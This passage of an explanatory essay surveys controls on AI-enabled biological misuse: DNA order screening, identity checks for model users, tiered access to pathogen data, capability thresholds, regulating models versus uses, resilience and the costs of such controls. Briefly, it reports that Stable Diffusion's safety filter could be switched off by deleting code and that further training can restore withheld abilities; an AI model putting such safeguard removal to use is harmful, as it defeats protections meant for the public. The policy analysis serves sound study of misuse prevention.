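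Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) work at Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that funds biosecurity projects. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, they write that by 2030 they want more than 80 percent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90 percent to identify sequences of concern in realistic tests. If the second figure applies to the suppliers that screen, about 72 percent of all suppliers would catch a dangerous order. They also want to keep it uncertain which suppliers might let an order through, because a buyer who could find the other 28 percent would have little trouble getting a dangerous order filled.

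Monrad and colleagues accept that screening could become less robust than they once hoped, and say they would give it lower priority if that happened. They have started to look at other physical steps, including contract laboratories that run experiments for clients, automated laboratories, and the supply of live pathogens.

### Deciding who gets access

Developers of AI models can check their users in a similar way. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, which began in February 2026, lets security professionals prove their identity and lets companies apply for whole teams. The models then refuse fewer requests from verified users, who are still forbidden to make malware or steal data. In biology, OpenAI and Anthropic both said in 2025 that they could relax some safeguards for vetted research organisations.

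Checking users' names and employers deters misuse even though it doesn't reveal what they intend to do. People who have given their real name and employer have more to lose, and investigators would know where to start. These checks also let a developer keep strict rules for anonymous users without refusing everyone who has a professional need.

Identity checks are least effective against insiders. The FBI concluded that a scientist at an American army biodefence laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. He would have passed almost any check of his identity and employer.

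Governments could also limit access to the data that developers need to train dangerous models. Bloomfield and colleagues propose five Biosecurity Data Levels for newly created data on pathogens:

| Level | What the data would help a model learn | Main control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Everything not listed below, which is nearly all biology | None, or optional monitoring |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect humans, animals, plants or fungi | Managed access with logs |
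| 2 | How certain animal viruses cross between species, survive in the environment or avoid detection | Accredited identity |
| 3 | How human viruses spread, cause disease or resist treatment | Approval of each use |
| 4 | What makes potential pandemic viruses worse than their natural forms | Screening in advance, with the strictest monitoring |

For the top two levels, scientists would work in a trusted research environment. They would send their code to a secure computer that holds the data, and only checked results could leave. Health researchers already do this with patient records, for example through OpenSAFELY in England, but nobody has yet shown that the approach works for training large AI models. Any model trained there on the most hazardous data would have to stay inside.

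The levels depend on what a model could learn from the data, so they apply equally to a vaccine developer and a weapons programme. Bloomfield and colleagues want the rules to cover privately funded scientists too, and want restrictions lifted on data about any pathogen causing a major outbreak, when fast sharing matters most. The proposal can do little about data that are already public, or about models that gain the same abilities from unrestricted data.

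Access controls stop working once a developer publishes a model's weights, because the developer can't delete other people's copies. People who have the weights can also remove the model's safeguards. Anderljung and Hazell report that users of early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion could switch off its safety filter by deleting a few lines of code. Further training can also partly restore abilities that a developer left out, as happened with Evo 2's abilities involving human viruses.

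A developer unsure of a model's danger has a reason to wait, because it can still release the model later. But waiting delays the benefits of open models, which let outside researchers study a system closely and let hospitals use one without sending patient records to another company. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that data controls could make open release safer, because anyone who wanted to restore a missing ability would first have to get the restricted data.

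### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer must add safeguards, regardless of what the model was built for. The developer tests the model for dangerous abilities before release. If the model reaches the threshold, the developer must protect its weights from theft, block certain answers or delay the release. Under Anthropic's policy in 2025, for example, stricter safeguards applied to a model that could significantly help people with a basic technical background make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

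Anthropic applied those safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold. OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent two months later. Neither company had shown that its model would really help a novice make a weapon. Taking precautions without such proof is sensible if the potential harm is severe and the safeguards are narrow enough that most users never notice them.

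Capability thresholds track danger more closely than the computing power used in training, which the EU AI Act uses to identify the most capable models, but they are much harder to measure. If a company set its threshold at a doubling of beginners' odds of success in the laboratory and relied on one trial the size of the largest published so far, it would have nearly a two-in-three chance of missing a model that had reached the threshold.

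Wang and colleagues have a more general doubt about tests that developers run before release, because a test of the model alone leaves out who uses it, with what other tools and in what setting, all of which influence its effect. They make this criticism of SB 1047, a California bill vetoed in 2024 that would have required developers to assess whether their models could enable critical harm.

Most thresholds so far are policies that companies write, test and can change themselves. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires the largest developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, but lets them choose the thresholds. Chan and colleagues want thresholds tied to duties for everyone involved, so that the duties of model developers, DNA suppliers and laboratories all increase as capabilities grow.

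### The model or its uses

People who agree that intent is a poor test still disagree about where to put controls. Wang and colleagues prefer rules for individual uses over rules for general-purpose models, because the uses raise such different concerns that a rule for the whole model can hardly address any of them properly.

Rules about a technology's design can also encourage people to design around them. Wang and colleagues give the example of European rules on crops altered with recombinant DNA. Seed companies turned to chemicals and radiation, which cause random mutations. The resulting crops fell outside the rules, although they may be at least as risky as the crops the rules covered.

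The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor similarly conclude in *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (2024) that the main defences against misuse belong outside the model, in places such as email services and web browsers, where more context is available. In their best-known example, someone asks a model to write a persuasive email. The model can't tell whether the email is for marketing or phishing, because that depends on who will receive it and what it links to.

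Supporters of early controls mostly accept this about phishing. Anderljung and Hazell say that blocking phishing emails at the model would be hard and could interfere with honest use. They argue for acting early against harms that are difficult to stop later or to repair. For instance, governments try to keep nuclear weapons from spreading because it is difficult to defend a city against one, and punishing the person who released a deadly virus would not end the epidemic.

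Wang and colleagues allow for this argument. They would accept rules based on a model's technical properties as a last resort if rules on uses are impractical, the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. They mention AI-assisted pandemics as a possible case.

These conditions are in some tension. Wang and colleagues want the harm to be "plausible and evidence-based", but they also say that catastrophic harms often have little or no historical data. Applying the evidence requirement strictly could rule out action until after the first disaster, but applying it loosely would allow action on almost any frightening story. Laboratory trials and tests of screening software provide evidence without a disaster, but so far people have interpreted that evidence quite differently.

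The two sides agree more about DNA screening, which happens after the model has produced its output but before anyone has a pathogen. Wang and colleagues favour controls of this kind, which they call structural constraints, and recommend that regulators check whether AI is weakening the ones that existing laws depend on. AI probably weakens rules that rely on scarce biological knowledge more than rules that rely on scarce materials.

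### Limiting the damage

Resilience means preparing so that an attack does less harm. Gronvall calls DNA screening only one tool among many and wants more money for vaccine research and hospital preparedness. These measures would help against any epidemic, whether it began with a terrorist, a laboratory accident or an infected animal. Early detection also helps whatever the cause. In July 2026, the Cabinet Office's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026) announced a new approach to monitoring for biological threats.

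Halving the damage from an attack reduces the expected loss as much as halving its probability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a deliberate epidemic has a 1 percent chance of occurring each year, a natural one has a 2 percent chance, and either would cost $1 trillion. A control that halves the chance of the deliberate epidemic saves an expected $5 billion a year. Preparations that halve the damage from both save an expected $15 billion a year, or $12.5 billion if the control is already in place.

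Resilience to common harms is already routine. Anderljung and Hazell cite an estimate that people would see 300 times as many spam emails if companies hadn't invested in stopping them. American law generally limits a cardholder's losses from fraud to $50, which gives banks a strong reason to prevent it. The rule works without anyone predicting how the next fraud will be carried out.

Resilience still does not prevent all harm, since people fall ill before a vaccine is ready. Preparation is also easy to neglect, because a government pays for it every year and may see no benefit for decades.

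### What the controls cost

Identity checks exclude some people who mean no harm. A university virologist can easily show a letter from an employer, but a self-taught security researcher or a scientist at a little-known institute may have nothing similar. Anderljung and Hazell add that academics who lose access to leading models can't examine their flaws, so a restriction meant to improve safety can also reduce it. Delays also exclude people. Bloomfield and colleagues note that committees at the US National Institutes of Health can take months to decide on requests for human genetic data, and that appeals are difficult or impossible. They propose guaranteed deadlines and appeals to a neutral body.

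Monitoring reduces privacy. The American screening policy will require suppliers to keep customers' records for at least eight years. For the most sensitive pathogen data, Bloomfield and colleagues suggest tracking how scientists type and move their cursors, and using facial recognition. Such measures might be acceptable for a few hundred specialists with access to that data, but they would be much harder to defend for everyone who uses a chatbot.

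Some controls work better when people don't know the details. Anderljung and Hazell compare them to speed cameras, which drivers can avoid if they know the locations. But someone who doesn't know why a system refused them can't easily show that the refusal was wrong. A partial solution is to publish who must comply and how to appeal, keep the detection methods secret, and have an independent body inspect those methods.

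Access controls give power to whoever grants access. Wang and colleagues observe that a few companies already have great influence over who can build on general-purpose models. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor favor resilience over limiting who may have powerful AI, partly because such limits concentrate power. Access controls also assume that the people who run them will not misuse the technology themselves. A government that decides who counts as a legitimate user will normally include itself, but Anderljung and Hazell's examples of misuse include the Chinese government's use of AI surveillance to persecute Uyghurs.
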